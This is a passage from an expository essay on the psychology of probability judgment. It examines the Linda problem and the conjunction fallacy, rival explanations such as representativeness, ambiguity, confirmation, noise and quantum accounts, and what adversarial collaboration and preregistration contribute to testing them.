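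Griffiths and colleagues say that Bayesian models are no more flexible than others, and that their flexibility is easier to see because anyone who builds one must state the prior. For example, people recognise common words more easily than rare ones. To explain this, many models of reading assume that a word's starting activation depends on the logarithm of its frequency, and their makers chose the logarithm because it fits the data. A Bayesian model of reading instead takes each word's prior probability from counts of how often it appears in print. Griffiths and colleagues also deny that most Bayesian researchers want to show that people are optimal. They say these researchers compare behaviour with an ideal solution to find out what problem people are solving.

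Bowers and Davis (2012) reply that researchers have to assume near-optimal behaviour to begin such an analysis, and that in practice they do treat a model's success as evidence that people are close to optimal. Whatever researchers intend, the success of one fitted model gives the framework little support. Worrall's point about wavelengths applies here, because data used to set a prior support the finished model only if there is other evidence that people reason in a Bayesian way.

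Both sides agree that arbitrary priors are a problem. One remedy is to get the prior from a source other than the judgments it is meant to explain. In a 2006 study of everyday predictions, Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected real statistics on the quantities in question and derived their model's predictions directly from those statistics. We could check the defence of the doctors in a similar way, by asking them what share of the patients they send for the test have cancer. If they say two thirds, the high prior has independent support, but if they say one in 200 and still answer 99.5%, the defence fails.

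## The Linda problem: rival explanations of one error

One way to explain an error is to claim that people sensibly answered a question other than the intended one. Such a claim is more than a just-so story if it also implies how to reword the question so that the error disappears. Psychologists have tested several explanations of this kind on the Linda problem, a short puzzle about probability.

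Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable than the shorter one. Yet 89% of undergraduates with no training in statistics ranked the longer statement higher, as did 90% of graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course and 85% of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced ones. Judging "A and B" to be more probable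 than A, or than B, is called the conjunction fallacy.

### What resemblance predicted

Tversky and Kahneman explain the error by representativeness, the habit of judging probability by resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist but not a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" matches her better than "bank teller" does. Adding a detail to a description can never make it more probable, but one that fits improves the match. People who judge probability by the match will therefore sometimes judge the longer description more probable.

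The representativeness heuristic was built to explain the gambler's fallacy, but not the conjunction fallacy. Kahneman and Tversky published the heuristic in 1972. They reasoned that a person or event can resemble a subclass more than the class that contains it, and in 1974 they began testing people on problems where this happens. The conjunction fallacy therefore counts as a new prediction of the heuristic, even though earlier studies had found that people overestimate the chance that two things are both true.

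Tversky and Kahneman ran the experiment in two versions. In one, some participants ranked a list that contained the feminist bank teller, and others ranked a list that contained the bank teller. In the other, which is the famous form of the problem, participants ranked a list that contained both. Tversky and Kahneman expected the error in the first version, because nobody could compare the two statements. They expected people who saw both to notice the overlap and apply the rule. Instead, undergraduates in both versions gave the feminist bank teller an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is most probable. Representativeness was compatible with either outcome, because it did not specify when people would apply the rule instead of relying on their impression.

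### Rewording the question

If a host offers "coffee, or coffee with milk", guests take plain "coffee" to mean black coffee. Similarly, people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. If so, it is not an error to think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller. This reading also explains why almost everyone obeyed the rule when the experimenters left out the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman. Without the sketch, most people would think a bank teller is probably not an active feminist.

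If the misreading fully explained the error, the error should disappear when nobody sees both statements, and it did not. In another comparison of separate groups, 115 people at a 1982 forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of events in the following year. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14% on average. The other put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%. As Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, the first group cannot have taken the question to mean "a break but no invasion", because nobody had mentioned an invasion to them. However, comparing separate groups also has a weakness. Michael Birnbaum showed in 1999 that one group of people will rate 9 as a larger number than another group rates 221, presumably because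 each group compares its number with different ones.

Tversky and Kahneman also tried to stop people from reading "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". When people rated both statements on a nine-point scale, 82% rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. When the shorter statement included the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the figure fell to 57%. Later researchers added "bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option, so people had no reason to read plain "bank teller" that way. The psychologist Katya Tentori reviews these studies in *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* and reports that the error became less common but remained prevalent. The misreading seems to account for some of the original errors but not all.

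Another suggestion is that people take "probable" to mean "plausible" or "believable", which are ordinary meanings of the word. If so, the error should vanish when the question avoids the word "probable". Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 people which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% chose the feminist bank teller, well below the 85% who had called it more probable. A second betting problem also avoided the word "and". A die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times, and people could win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared. Two of the options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't appear without it. But it has a higher share of green, which makes it look more typical of this die, and 65% of the 125 people who played for real money chose it.

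Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found far fewer errors on the Linda problem when they paid people a little for a correct answer, and fewer still when people could discuss it in small groups.

The usual format may also hide the fact that one class lies inside the other. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The narrower class got the higher figure from 65% of people. When people were asked instead "how many of the 100 participants", only 25% made this error. The rate fell to 11% when they also estimated the number of men over 55 beforehand. Later, Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer told people about 200 women who fitted Linda's description and asked how many belonged to each class, and the error disappeared.

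Tversky and Kahneman thought that asking for counts helps because people picture a group of individuals and can see that one class includes the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought it helps because "how many" has fewer possible meanings than "how probable". If each person estimates only one class, Tversky and Kahneman's explanation predicts that the error should return, because people can't notice that one class includes the other, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer's predicts that it should not, because the wording is still clear. Kahneman and Tversky ran this comparison in 1996. Most people who estimated both classes obeyed the conjunction rule, but separate groups estimated more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers.

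### Two nearly identical rankings

As they had done with occupations, Tversky and Kahneman compared resemblance with probability. They had 88 undergraduates rank the eight statements by how much Linda resembles the typical member of each class. The average ranks correlated at 0.98 with the average ranks for probability. In a similar problem about an unimaginative man named Bill, the correlation was 0.96.

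A correlation this high is weaker evidence about the disputed pair than it looks. Suppose one person ranks the eight statements purely by resemblance, and another copies that ranking but moves "feminist bank teller" to just below "bank teller", as the conjunction rule requires. If the two statements were adjacent in the first ranking, the rank correlation between the two people would still be 0.98. If two other statements stood between them, it would be 0.86. Much of the agreement comes from the other six statements, and a careful reasoner would rank many of those by resemblance too, because typical things are usually common.

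The two rankings could also be the same judgment measured twice. If people take "how probable" to mean "how well does this fit her", then both tasks measured resemblance, and the correlation shows only that people answer consistently. Tversky and Kahneman found questions on which the two judgments differ. Most people (65%) thought it more representative of a Hollywood actress to be divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic, but 83% of another group thought that more actresses vote Democratic. So people can distinguish resemblance from frequency, at least when the question is about numbers of people. But resemblance did not determine their judgments of frequency here, and representativeness does not predict which questions will be like Linda's.

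Whether the correlation is a new prediction therefore depends on which rival explanation it is tested against. Like the earlier result for occupations, it counts against the view that people attend to how common each class is. It cannot count against the view that people take "probable" to mean "fitting", because that view implies the same correlation. The bets are better evidence against that view.

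### Kahneman and Hertwig design a test together

Hertwig replied to the 1996 result that people asked about "bank tellers and active feminists" may have counted everyone who was either, just as "We invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues. In Munich he gave separate groups of 30 students different wordings of the question about 1,000 women. On average, they estimated 132 bank tellers, 337 "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of the students who received the "and" wording, 30% asked the experimenter which meaning he intended.

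Kahneman agreed to design the next experiments with Hertwig instead of publishing another reply. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) call this an adversarial collaboration in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Hertwig and Kahneman both expected no error with "bank tellers who are feminists", because "who are" restricts the class. They disagreed about "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig thought this wording also could not mean everyone who was either a bank teller or a feminist, so he predicted no error. Kahneman predicted that the error would remain because people would still picture a typical feminist bank teller and compare Linda with her. He made the same prediction for "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and".

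Each group of participants received a different description and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. They did the same for James, a rebellious and artistic college dropout, for whom "artist" is the fitting detail and "Republican" the unfitting one. In Experiment 1, with about 108 people per group, everyone also estimated an unrelated "filler" class, such as high school teachers. Each side could then propose one further experiment. Hertwig removed the filler in Experiment 2, with about 96 people per group. In Experiment 3, Kahneman used five fillers and had about 40 people per group rank all the classes before estimating them.

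| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no filler) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Linda: bank tellers **and** feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Linda: bank tellers **and are** feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Linda: bank tellers **who are** feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
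| James: Republicans **and** artists | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 |
| James: Republicans **and are** artists | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 |
| James: Republicans **who are** artists | 26.5 | 24.0 | not tested |

In Experiment 1, the error appeared for Linda with all three wordings in the table and with "feminist bank tellers". Kahneman was right about "and are", but both sides were wrong about "who are". The error did not appear for James. In Experiment 2, it remained with "and" but disappeared with "and are" and "who are", the pattern Hertwig had predicted for Experiment 1. In Experiment 3, it returned with both wordings tested, for Linda and for James. Nobody had foreseen that the fillers would make such a difference.

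Afterwards the two sides agreed that a filler turns an estimate into a comparison. The error was more common among people whose two estimates added up to 100, although nobody had told them that the estimates should. Hertwig thought that the ambiguity of "and" explained Experiment 2 well and mattered less in the others. The estimates for James fit this. The estimate of 42.7 "Republicans and artists" was close to another group's estimate of 45.1 artists, as one would expect if many people counted everyone who was either. Hertwig also noticed that the fillers in Experiment 3 lowered the estimate for bank tellers but hardly changed the one for "bank tellers and are feminists", so an experimenter could make the error appear or disappear by choosing the fillers.

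Kahneman held that Experiments 1 and 3 had "conclusively rejected" the ambiguity explanation, and he called Experiment 2 a complete surprise. He proposed that people who judge a single class attend closely to the wording and notice that "and are" restricts it, while people who compare classes picture a typical member of each. He admitted that this explanation was post hoc, but he proposed tests of it. He predicted that slightly distracting people or putting them in a good mood would bring the error back, and that having them read the items aloud would reduce it. These predictions make the repair acceptable by Popper's standard. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (2025) reports a rough counterpart of the last test, in which thinking aloud reduced adults' errors in judgments about people but not in a task about objective probabilities.

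Later evidence has cast doubt on the result that prompted the repair. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the design without fillers on 1,032 people online. For Linda, the estimates were 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for the conjunction worded with "and", and 19.6 for the conjunction worded with "and are". The error appeared with "and are" under the conditions in which it had vanished in 2001. This finding counts against Hertwig's account and removes the result that Kahneman's repair was meant to explain. Tentori and Crupi (2012) had also checked how people interpreted "and", and their results contradicted the claim that misreading the word produces the error.

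The results for James are a problem for Kahneman's side. Chandrashekar and colleagues found no error with either wording, although his description, like Linda's, was written to fit one class and not the other. This is possibly because people saw less contrast between the classes. They estimated that 36 in 100 people like James were artists and 18 were Republicans, compared with 58 feminists and 10 bank tellers for Linda. Mellers and colleagues had already suggested, after the fact, that a small gap leaves less room for the error. Representativeness does not specify how large the gap must be for the error to occur.

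### Writing the prediction down first

In the protocol that Mellers and colleagues recommend, an arbiter records what each side predicts and how it would interpret an unwelcome result, so that nobody can misremember later. A single team can do part of this by preregistering its study, which means publishing its hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Preregistration guards against what Norbert Kerr, in *HARKing* (1998), called "hypothesizing after the results are known", or presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it all along. Kerr's survey data suggested that researchers widely practise at least some forms of this and widely disapprove of it. Repeating a study can also expose the practice, but only after it has done harm, as the Embassy of Good Science's *Data driven hypotheses without disclosure (‘HARKing’)* points out.

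A preregistered prediction is made before the results are known, but it may not distinguish between theories. A team could preregister that people will rank the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, find that they do, and truthfully report a successful prediction, even though every explanation in the dispute implies that result. Kahneman and Hertwig had to look for a wording on which their predictions differed. Their collaboration did not prevent explanations after the fact, but it made clear which explanations those were.

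Some critics of the concern with HARKing doubt that the timing of a hypothesis matters so much. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2019) reviews twelve harms that Kerr attributed to the practice. He argues that Kerr's claims are misconceived, blame HARKing for harms with other causes, lack evidence, or overlook safeguards such as peer review and public data. Registering a weak theory early also adds no support for it. Suppose Tversky and Kahneman had registered in 1974 that people judge by resemblance unless they notice the rule. Both the later results and the opposite results would have agreed with this. If they had registered their more specific expectation, that people who see both statements will obey the rule, the record would show a failed prediction. Registration is useful in that second case because it prevents a researcher from quietly replacing the specific expectation with the vague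 one.

### Support for the added detail

Some theories accept that people make a real error and attribute it to how they combine probabilities. People might, for example, average the low probability that Linda is a bank teller and the high probability that she is a feminist, which gives a number in between. Such theories predict that people will make the error more often when the added detail is more probable. Tentori, Crupi and Russo proposed in 2013 that the error depends instead on inductive confirmation, which is how far the evidence supports the added detail.

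Evidence *e* confirms a hypothesis *h* if it makes *h* more probable than it was before, that is, if P(*h* | *e*) > P(*h*). One common measure of the amount is

log [ P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*) ]

The ratio inside the brackets is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of the hypothesis. Suppose that 5% of people give music lessons, but 60% of those with a degree in violin performance do. Learning that someone has the degree raises the odds that she gives lessons from 1:19 to 3:2, a factor of about 28. If 90% of people own an umbrella whether or not they have the degree, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The degree therefore doesn't support the claim that she owns an umbrella, even though she is more likely to own an umbrella than to give lessons.

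At first, the account was only shown to be consistent with the available data, by Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), who called for further experiments. The 2013 study tested a prediction that distinguished it from rival accounts, using added details for which support from the evidence and probability differed. Participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three statements: that O. is an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Most participants judged that the degree supported the music lessons more, but that the umbrella was more probable. Of the people who made the error of choosing a conjunction, 83% chose the music lessons and 17% the umbrella. In a version about a Swiss person, 79% of the errors involved "can ski" and 21% "has a driving license".

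These results contradict the averaging theories. In her review, Tentori also rejects accounts based on random noise in judgment. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues replied to the 2013 study, defending an account based on quantum probability. But the test does not separate confirmation from resemblance, because giving music lessons also fits a violinist better than owning an umbrella does. Tentori presents confirmation as a formal and more general version of representativeness. Confirmation can be calculated from probabilities, which partly answers Gigerenzer's complaint that the heuristic is too vague.

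If support drives the error, people who see more support in the evidence should make the error more often. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, gave 80 people five problems, including Linda and the violinist, and asked them to rate the probabilities and how well the evidence supported the added detail. In the three problems that described the person, the support ratings did not predict who made the error. In the two without a description, the link was significant in one statistical model and just short of significance in another. All five added details were well supported, so the study could test only whether differences among fairly high ratings mattered, which is a less direct test than comparing music lessons with an umbrella.

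Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2025), in *The conjunction fallacy*, identify a flaw in the 2013 design. Once someone has mentioned a violin degree, music lessons are relevant to the conversation but an umbrella is not, so relevance could explain the difference just as well as support does. In two experiments they made the added detail relevant without changing how probable or well supported it was, and people made the error more often. Relevance can therefore raise the error rate by itself, though this does not show that support has no effect.

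Stories always suggest what is relevant, which is one reason to test the conjunction fallacy without them. Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026), in *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, have begun to do so with simple visual stimuli. Trpin and Hartmann, in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, look for new tests in the theories themselves. They argue that accounts based on confirmation, or on how well the statements cohere, have counter-intuitive consequences in scenarios that nobody had yet tried on participants.

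## Noise as an explanation of probability errors

Most explanations of the Linda problem assume that people replace the rules of probability with something else, such as resemblance, averaging or support from the evidence. Fintan Costello, a computer scientist, and Paul Watts, a mathematical physicist, propose that people follow the rules but make random mistakes. They set out this "probability theory plus noise" model in a 2014 paper in *Psychological Review*. The model explains several errors that psychologists already knew about. It also implies that some of these errors should cancel when people's answers are added and subtracted in the right way (Costello and Watts, 2012, *Surprisingly Rational*).

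### Counting with mistakes

Suppose a woman in Ireland wants to judge how often the weather is frosty. In the model, she goes through the days she remembers, counts the frosty ones and divides by the total. She misreads each day with a small probability *d*, and she is as likely to take a frosty day for a frost-free one as the reverse. Say she remembers 100 days, 30 of them frosty, and *d* is 0.1. On average she correctly counts 27 of the 30 frosty days and wrongly adds 7 of the other 70. That makes 34, so she estimates the probability at 0.34. In general, if the true proportion in memory is P, the average estimate is

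(1 − *d*) × P + *d* × (1 − P) = (1 − 2*d*)P + *d*

The mistakes are random, but they raise her estimate of frost because she has more frost-free days to misread than frosty ones. With *d* = 0.1, a true probability of 0.05 becomes 0.14 on average, 0.95 becomes 0.86, and 0.5 stays the same. Psychologists call this pull toward the middle conservatism and had observed it for decades. Several earlier theories also attributed it to noise.

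The formula also predicts subadditivity, a known error in which people's estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Suppose an event with a probability of 0.3 can happen in three separate ways, each with a probability of 0.1. The average estimate is 0.18 for each part, or 0.54 in total, but only 0.34 for the whole. Misreading inflates the estimate for each part separately, so with *n* parts the excess is (*n* − 1)*d*. The excess should disappear for two events that cover all the possibilities, such as frost and no frost, because 0.34 and 0.66 add up to 1. People's answers follow this pattern too. In a 1994 review of the evidence, Tversky and Derek Koehler attributed the excess to the attention that naming the parts draws to them, but they needed a separate assumption to explain the pairs that add up to 1.

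Explaining the conjunction fallacy takes one more step. If 20 of the 100 days are both frosty and windy, the average estimates are 0.34 for "frosty" and 0.26 for "frosty and windy", which is the right order. But individual estimates vary around these averages. If each one rests on a fresh sample of 25 remembered days, about one person in five will rate "frosty and windy" higher by chance. The mistake should be most common when the two averages are close, which happens when one event is unlikely and the other likely. Experiments had already found this pattern.

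So far the theory has only accommodated known biases, though it explains a lot with one number. Costello and Watts say that their case against heuristics rests on the noise cancelling out when certain estimates are combined, not on explaining these biases.

### Errors that should cancel

If we add the probability of frost to the probability of wind, we count the days with both twice. This gives a rule that holds for any two events:

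P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Now suppose that people's estimates contain the errors the model describes, with *d* = 0.1.

| Event | True probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A (frosty) | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| B (windy) | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| A and not B | 0.1 | 0.18 |

All the estimates are wrong, but 0.34 + 0.58 − 0.26 − 0.66 is exactly 0. Each estimate is 0.8 times the true probability plus 0.1. The 0.1s cancel because two estimates are added and two are subtracted, which leaves 0.8 times a sum that is zero by the rule. The same thing happens for any value of *d* and any pair of events.

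By another rule of probability, P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) must also be zero, because every frosty day is either windy or not. This expression adds two terms and subtracts only one, so one *d* should be left over. The estimates give 0.26 + 0.18 − 0.34 = 0.10, which is *d*. The model therefore predicts both where the errors will disappear and how large they will be elsewhere.

Costello and Watts argue that heuristics give no reason to expect errors in the four probabilities to cancel. A person who judged each probability by some rule of thumb would make four separate errors, which would cancel only if something had adjusted them to one another.

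### Two studies of Irish weather

The first test used answers that Costello had collected for a 2009 paper on a different question. Eighty-three students had estimated the probability of weather events such as "cloudy", "cold", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold" on a randomly chosen day in Ireland. The 12 pairs of events gave 996 values of the sum that should be zero, and these averaged 0.66 on the students' 100-point scale. The same answers contained many errors. Students rated 49% of the "and" events as more probable than one of their parts, and 51% of the "or" events as less probable than one of theirs. Students who made many such errors had averages about as close to zero as the others.

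The answers already existed, but the model had not been built to fit that sum, so the result was still a new test of it.

In a new experiment using nine pairs of events, 66 students also judged the probability of combinations such as "cold and not windy". The sum that should be zero averaged −3.90, which is small but further from zero than chance would usually put an average of 594 answers. A second sum that the model also sets to zero, P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B), averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts pooled the two and reported −0.01, which makes the model look more accurate than either result does separately.

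They also calculated four sums that should each leave one *d*, and these averaged between 22.5 and 26.5. Two further sums that should leave 2*d* averaged 48.7 and 52.7. This is a striking table, but simple algebra guarantees part of it. One of the sums that should equal 2*d* is

P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + 2 × P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B)

This is just the leftover for A plus the leftover for B, so it will be about twice as large as either whenever those two are similar, whatever people answer. The sums that should be zero are likewise differences between the sums that should equal *d*. Observing that the four leftovers are equal and observing that the differences are zero are the same observation. (The reported averages do not quite obey this algebra. The second zero sum should equal 26.23 − 26.50 = −0.27, not 3.82, so at least one figure must contain a slip. With −0.27 the pooled average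 would be about −2.)

Costello and Watts then estimated *d* for each student from these leftovers, and found that students with a higher *d* committed more conjunction fallacies (a correlation of 0.57). This result is also less informative than it looks, because *d* and the number of fallacies are calculated from the same answers. A student who gives high estimates for conjunctions will have both large leftovers and many fallacies.

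The evidence that remains after these deductions is still useful. The errors in four different judgments nearly cancelled out, even though the data were full of fallacies, and the estimates for the parts exceeded the estimate for the whole by a similar amount in several different sums.

### Averaging gives zero as well

Håkan Nilsson, Peter Juslin and Anders Winman replied in 2016 that a heuristic inconsistent with probability theory can produce the same cancellation. In their model, people judge "A and B" by taking a weighted average of the two separate probabilities, with more weight on the lower one. For "A or B", they put more weight on the higher one.

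If the estimates for A and B are 0.3 and 0.6, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, averaging gives 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 for "A and B" and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54 for "A or B". These add up to 0.90, and so do 0.3 and 0.6. The difference between the two totals is zero for every pair of events, as long as the two sets of weights mirror each other. This happens without using the rules of probability, because the averages only divide the same total differently.

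Averaging also makes the estimates for "A and B" and "A and not B" add up to more than the estimate for A. With the same weights, the estimate for "A and not B" is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the excess is 0.36 + 0.32 − 0.30 = 0.38. Unlike *d*, the excess changes from one pair of events to another.

The noise theory was therefore not built to explain the result of zero, but the averaging model predicts it too. The result counts against theories in which the errors for "and" and "or" are unrelated, but it gives no reason to prefer noise to averaging. Costello and Watts instead argued against averaging by looking at how often people commit the conjunction fallacy. A weighted average always lies above the lower of the two numbers being averaged, so the averaging model implies that at least half of people will commit the fallacy for practically any pair of events, even after one adds random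 noise. In an experiment that John Fisk and Nick Pidgeon published in 1996, only 7% of people committed it for one pair of unlikely events.

### Extra noise for conjunctions

In the noise model, when "A and B" is almost as probable as A, estimates of the two vary around nearly the same average, so either is about equally likely to come out higher. The model therefore predicts that the rate of the conjunction fallacy can approach 50% but never exceed it, whereas the rates observed in the Linda problem were far higher.

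In the 2014 paper, Costello and Watts attributed these rates to flaws in the original problem and said that better-controlled experiments gave rates of about 50% or lower. They also pointed out that the ceiling came from a simplifying assumption, that people misread conjunctions exactly as often as single events. In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (2016), they called the high rates a challenge for their model and replaced that assumption. They proposed that people misread single events with probability *d* but conjunctions and "or" events with a slightly higher probability, *d* + Δ*d*.

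Suppose a person remembers 100 people like Linda, of whom 5 are bank tellers and 4 are feminist bank tellers. If she misreads 10% of these memories when judging bank tellers and 15% when judging feminist bank tellers (*d* = 0.1, Δ*d* = 0.05), her average estimate is 0.14 for bank tellers and 0.178 for feminist bank tellers. The higher misreading rate raises the average estimate for the rarer class above that for the more common one, so more than half of people can make the error.

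The repair looks ad hoc at first, since it was made to save the model from a result its authors had known about from the start. Whether it is ad hoc depends on what else supports it and what else it predicts.

The assumption that people judge conjunctions with more noise than single events has an independent basis in statistics, since a quantity calculated from two uncertain quantities is usually more uncertain than either. To decide whether a remembered day was frosty and windy, a person has to make two judgments, and either may go wrong. Costello and Watts found some support in a 2009 study by Jiaying Zhao, Anuj Shah and Daniel Osherson, who showed people sets of 20 coloured shapes and asked for the probability that a random item was, for example, red, or a red square. Estimates for conjunctions varied more from person to person and were less accurate, with an average error of 0.08 compared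 with 0.03 for single features.

But the principle supports only more error, while the repair needs error that is equally likely in both directions. Suppose a person reads frost and wind separately, misreads each with a probability of 0.1, and counts a day only if she reads both as present. She then counts a calm, frost-free day only if she makes two mistakes, which happens on one such day in 100. With the frequencies in the table above, her average estimate for "frosty and windy" is 0.21, lower than the 0.26 of the original model, so two separate readings would make the fallacy rarer. The fitted model also doesn't match people's estimates well. When 40% of the items fitted a conjunction, people's average estimates were 50% and 51% in two experiments, while the model gives 42%. When 80% fitted, people said 80% and 78%, and the model gives 75%. Errors in both directions should pull estimates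 toward one half, but people seem to have overestimated conjunctions.

The extra noise also has a cost. The sum that used to be exactly zero now has an average of

2Δ*d* × (P(A) + P(B) − 1)

For the frosty and windy days this is 2 × 0.05 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.01. A sum that differed reliably from zero for any pair of events would have counted against the original model. The new model allows small differences, but it predicts that the sum will be slightly positive for pairs of common events and slightly negative for pairs of rare ones. Averaging with mirrored weights does not predict this pattern.

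Costello and Watts looked for it in the answers from the first weather study, which they split by whether the question asked for a probability or a number of days out of 100. This gave 24 averages, one for each pair in each format. The sum had the predicted sign in 19 of the 24, and ranged from −0.07 for frosty and thundery days to 0.09 for cold and windy ones. Its correlation with P(A) + P(B) − 1 was 0.58. Some of that correlation arises because the estimates for A and B appear on both sides of the comparison, so a chance error in either shifts both numbers in the same direction. A second version of the test avoids this problem by replacing P(A) + P(B) with P(A and B) + P(A or B), which should equal it. Those estimates enter the sum with a minus sign, so chance errors in them would produce a negative correlation. The correlation was still positive, at 0.43.

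By Popper's standard, assuming extra noise is not ad hoc, because the assumption led to a prediction that could have failed but held. However, the test used old answers on which the original model had already been tested.

Costello and Watts's other evidence is weaker. They simulated Fisk and Pidgeon's experiment, which covered 29 conjunctions, and matched the error rates to within 3.9 percentage points on average. They set the true probability of each conjunction separately to whatever value gave the closest match, so they fitted 29 rates with 29 free parameters. They reply that the rules of probability confine each parameter to a range of about 0.15, so the model can reach only about 1 in 10²⁴ of the possible combinations of probabilities. But the fit depends on which error rates the model can produce, and in the simulation, changing a conjunction's probability by 0.15 is enough to move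 its error rate from near zero to more than half. They concede that the simulation shows a match and not a detailed prediction. The match was also incomplete, since people rated 9.1% of conjunctions as more probable than both of their parts, while the simulated people did so for only 1.5%.

### The quantum account

In 2011, Busemeyer and colleagues explained the conjunction fallacy with the mathematics of quantum theory, in which measuring one thing can change the result of measuring another. Their model represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length 1 and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the square of the length of the arrow's shadow along the answer's direction.

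In a toy version, suppose Linda's description leaves the arrow 30 degrees from "feminist" and 80 degrees from "bank teller". The direct probability of "bank teller" is the square of the cosine of 80 degrees, or 0.03. If people consider "feminist" first, its probability is 0.75, and the arrow then points along "feminist", only 50 degrees from "bank teller". Thinking of Linda as a feminist has made it easier to see her as a bank teller, so the second step has a probability of 0.41. The probability of both is therefore 0.31, higher than the 0.03 for "bank teller" alone.

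The detour makes a difference only if the two events are "incompatible", meaning that a person cannot assess them together. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that this happens when the events are not known to occur together, or when judging them requires different background knowledge. For compatible events, the quantum rules are the same as the ordinary ones. (The same mathematics makes predictions about the order of survey questions, which are a separate matter.)

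Costello, Watts and Fisher (2018), in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, worked out where the quantum account and the noise model disagree, and tested them in four experiments. Two of these reanalysed the weather studies. Cloudy and cold days are familiar, and people need much the same knowledge to judge both, so Costello and colleagues classed the weather pairs as compatible. The quantum account then implies few conjunction fallacies, beyond occasional slips, but the actual rates ranged from 37% to 66%. They checked their inference of compatibility by looking for order effects. The quantum account says that people consider the likelier event first, so they compared people who thought A more likely than B with people who thought the reverse. The two groups' estimates for the conjunction differed significantly in only one of the 12 pairs, which was the pair with the lowest fallacy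 rate.

Another test of the quantum account does not depend on compatibility. In this account, a direct judgment of B can differ from the total of "A and B" and "B and not A" by an amount called interference. Interference raises one of the leftover sums and lowers another equally, so if one is positive the other must be negative. A third sum contains no interference, so it must be zero. In the weather data, all three sums were positive for all nine pairs, and the one the account requires to be zero ranged from 0.38 to 0.67.

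This refutes the quantum account as it stood in 2011, but it does not show that interference is absent. If people follow the quantum rules and also misread their memories, noise would add a positive amount to both sums, and both would stay positive as long as the interference was smaller than that amount. Costello and colleagues doubted that anyone could extend the quantum account to fit, but adding noise in this way would give the right signs. Busemeyer and others have since combined quantum probabilities with a noisy sampling process in a model called the quantum sequential sampler.

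The weather data also pose a difficulty for the noise model, which allows the four sums for a pair to differ by no more than 2Δ*d*. For cloudy and rainy days the sums ranged from 0.13 to 0.43, which would need a Δ*d* of at least 0.15, far more than the "small increase" that Costello and colleagues describe. The average leftover of about 0.25 was also higher than they thought plausible for *d*. They noted that the distribution was lopsided, with a most common value nearer 0.1, but the formula that connects the sums to *d* applies to the average.

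The remaining two experiments used pairs of events in which A causes B. Busemeyer and colleagues assume that people consider the cause first. Interference then affects only B, so people may rate "A and B" above B but should hardly ever rate it above A. The noise model does not distinguish causes from effects. Nineteen students judged future events such as a rise in Irish cigarette tax and a later fall in smoking. They rated "A and B" above A 33.7% of the time and above B 29.7% of the time. In an online experiment, 85 people ranked statements such as that a man regularly eats a pint of ice cream for dessert and that he will become overweight in the next year. The fallacy rates were 18% for causes and 13% for effects, and 17% for both among people who saw A as a strong cause of B.

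These are distinguishing predictions, and the quantum account failed them. Adding noise to it would produce some errors about causes, but would not explain why they were as common as errors about effects. The result is weaker evidence for the noise model than against the quantum account, because any theory that ignores causal direction would also predict equal rates.

### Does support for the added detail matter?

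Crupi and Tentori, whose own account rests on inductive confirmation, raised two objections to the 2014 paper in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality* (2016). One is that noise would not make the answers rational, because people who follow the right rules but misread their memories still give systematically biased answers. Costello and colleagues accept this and call only the underlying process rational.

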